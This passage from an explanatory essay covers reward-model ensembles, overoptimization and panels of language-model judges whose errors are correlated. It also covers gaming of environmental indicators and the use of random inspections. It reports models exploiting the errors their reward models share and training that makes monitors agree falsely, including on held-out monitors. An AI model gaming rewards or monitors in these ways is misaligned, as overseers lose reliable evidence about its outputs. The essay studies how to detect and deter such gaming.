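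In 2012, the regulator approved random assignment, predetermined fees and rechecks by academic auditors, and it put them into practice in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study. 3ie's list of the changes does not include pay for accuracy. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since made random assignment of auditors part of its national Environment Audit Rules, which leave fees to later guidelines.

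### Ensembles of reward models

A developer training a language model can apply the same penalty by using several reward models, known as an ensemble, instead of one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-score experiment of Gao and colleagues with ensembles of five. The five models learned from the same data and differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the examples. The researchers also ran a version with a quarter of the training labels reversed to imitate disagreement among human raters.

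"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compared three rules for combining the scores of several reward models: the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. When the ensemble was used to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, the final gold score was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and about 75% higher when the training labels were noisy. With noisy labels, the average still led to overoptimization, but the other two rules did not.

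Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced it but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the final gold score was considerably lower.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used preferences from human raters and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models, so that they could compare ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained model with ensembles whose members came from different ones.

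One experiment used reward models to choose among 64 candidate summaries of online posts. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with one from the original language model. It preferred the chosen summary 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had made the choice, 87.3% when an ensemble whose members shared their original training had made it, and 90% when the ensemble's members had been trained separately from the start.

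Those ensembles averaged their models' scores. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average made little difference, and using the lowest score was worse overall. Most of the benefit therefore came from combining different models rather than from penalizing their disagreement.

Some exploits persisted with every ensemble. After training on an ensemble, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, versus about 8% of the answers that human raters had compared. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the goal was factual accuracy, they instead became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was hardly any disagreement to penalize.

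### Why the models share errors

The growth in length shows how this happens. In the human comparisons, the preferred summary was slightly longer on average, so any reward model trained on them can learn that longer is better. Almost none of the summaries in the data were as long as those the language model later wrote, so the reward models couldn't learn where the pattern stops, even when trained with different random seeds.

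The spread between models shows where the data allows different conclusions, but it doesn't reveal errors that all the models learned from the data. Training more models on the same data improves the estimate of the spread but still doesn't reveal these shared errors. The spread is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five models is typically off by about 71%.

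According to the 2026 survey of earlier methods in *RewardUQ*, ensembles remain the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty. Other techniques estimate it from a single model. Developers also use panels of language models as judges, and recent work has measured how much independent information these panels provide.

Suppose *n* judges are equally accurate and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ. Averaging their errors reduces the variance only as much as averaging those of

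*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.2, ten judges are worth 3.6 independent ones, and a thousand are worth slightly less than five.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested several panels on which of two answers was better.

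| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

When Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. A penalty for disagreement would not lower the score for the 9.1% of unanimous verdicts that were wrong.

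The three leading models come from different companies and were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors overlapped heavily. Adding weaker models makes a panel's errors more independent but doesn't always make the panel more accurate. On the main test set, a majority vote of the three leading models was 93.3% accurate, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. On a second set, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

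Other simple ways to diversify judges have also worked less well than hoped. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that mixing model families doesn't make errors independent if all the judges use the same prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. Possible causes include similar training and reading the rubric too literally, but the data can't distinguish between them.

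A judge can also share errors with the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. Comparing several judges doesn't help if they would all make that mistake.

### When the optimizer makes the readings agree

These panels graded fixed sets of answers. An optimizer scored on agreement can also look for actions that satisfy every indicator. It may spread cosmetic action across the indicators even without a penalty for disagreement, if each added point on a reading takes more effort than the last. Suppose adding *m* points to any reading takes 0.1*m*² units of effort, as in the lake model. Raising one reading by 3 takes 0.9 units, while raising three readings by 1 each takes only 0.3, gives the same average, and adds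 no disagreement to penalize.

The penalty works better if some indicators are hard to manipulate. If the team can manipulate only one of the three, setting *k* to 0.5 cuts the amount of cosmetic action worth taking by 71%. One indicator that is very hard to manipulate may therefore protect the stock better than several that are moderately hard to manipulate.

Training a language model can produce false agreement between reward models without any plan to deceive. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model on one reward model, different reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank its answers. A developer could have used that growing disagreement as a warning. But subtracting it from the reward favors answers on which the reward models agree, including bad answers that they all score highly. Low disagreement is then weaker evidence that the answers are good, because training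 is holding it down.

This can happen even when the trained model doesn't have access to every monitor. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, monitors that weren't used in training also became less accurate.

The Gujarat formula for accuracy pay also allowed false agreement. It averaged the signed differences between readings, so an auditor could, in principle, report one pollutant too low and another too high and still appear accurate. Averaging the absolute differences would prevent this.

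### When parts of the stock really differ

Indicators can also disagree when all of them are accurate. Suppose a forest owner replants a cleared hillside. Tree cover may recover within a few years, while the soil and the birds take decades. The readings might then be 3, 0 and 0, the same as after a trick that affects only tree cover. The penalty lowers the owner's score for real work because the soil and the birds haven't recovered yet.

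A heavy penalty can reward neglect. If the three readings are 9, 6 and 6 and *k* is 1, the score is 7 − 1.41 = 5.59. If the owner lets the healthiest part decline until all three readings are 6, the score rises to 6. Using the lowest reading as the score avoids rewarding the decline, but the owner still loses nothing by letting the 9 fall to 6.

The designer can allow for some disagreement between indicators by recording the usual gaps between them before scoring begins and penalizing only changes in those gaps. This works if one part of the forest has always been healthier than another, but not for replanting, where the gap changes because the parts recover at different speeds.

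Human raters can also disagree for good reasons. Kohli cites earlier research showing that people disagree systematically, not just randomly, over the kind of question in that study. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore measures disagreement among raters separately from the model's own uncertainty and gives each a weight. A designer could give rater disagreement a low weight, but would first have to know that it reflected reasonable differences and not a trick that had fooled some of the raters.

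### Inspecting instead of deducting

A deduction for disagreement between indicators equally penalizes districts that gamed an indicator and districts whose forests recovered unevenly. Inspectors can tell the two apart. Suppose the indicators disagree in 25 of 100 forest districts, ten because the district gamed one indicator and fifteen because parts of the forest really differ. A deduction would penalize all 25. Inspecting them would cost a quarter as much as inspecting every district, and the fifteen that gamed nothing would lose only some time.

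Inspecting only where indicators disagree would miss any district that had gamed all of them. If five of the other 75 districts had done so, a random inspection of 15 of the 75 would include one of them on average. Gujarat's colleges likewise chose at random which readings to repeat, so an auditor couldn't avoid a check by submitting figures that looked consistent.

Some developers now handle disagreement between models this way. Hahami and colleagues cite a method by Xu and others that sends answers to a stronger judge when the reward model is uncertain. When judges agree on a label, *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels on training data, estimates the probability that the label is correct and the probability that the judges share a bias. It updates both as it collects more judgments.

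More judgments from similar models may only repeat a bias they share. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of examples with trusted answers, which can reveal mistakes that all the judges make. They also recommend looking at which judges err together. If a flaw affects only a small group of judges, the average error correlation can fall even as the panel's majority verdicts become less reliable.

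Under India's 2025 audit rules, a government official's report is final if it conflicts with a registered auditor's. This avoids a long dispute, but it doesn't establish which report was right.

Inspections need penalties to deter gaming, and gaming is harder to catch when the indicators agree. Suppose gaming is worth 1 point to a district, and an inspection detects it 80% of the time. Inspectors always visit a district that games one indicator, so gaming becomes unprofitable if a district that is caught loses the point and is fined more than 0.25 points. A district that games all three indicators has a 20% chance of a visit and a 16% chance of being caught. The fine would then have to exceed 5.25 points, or the inspectors would have to visit more of the districts whose indicators agree.
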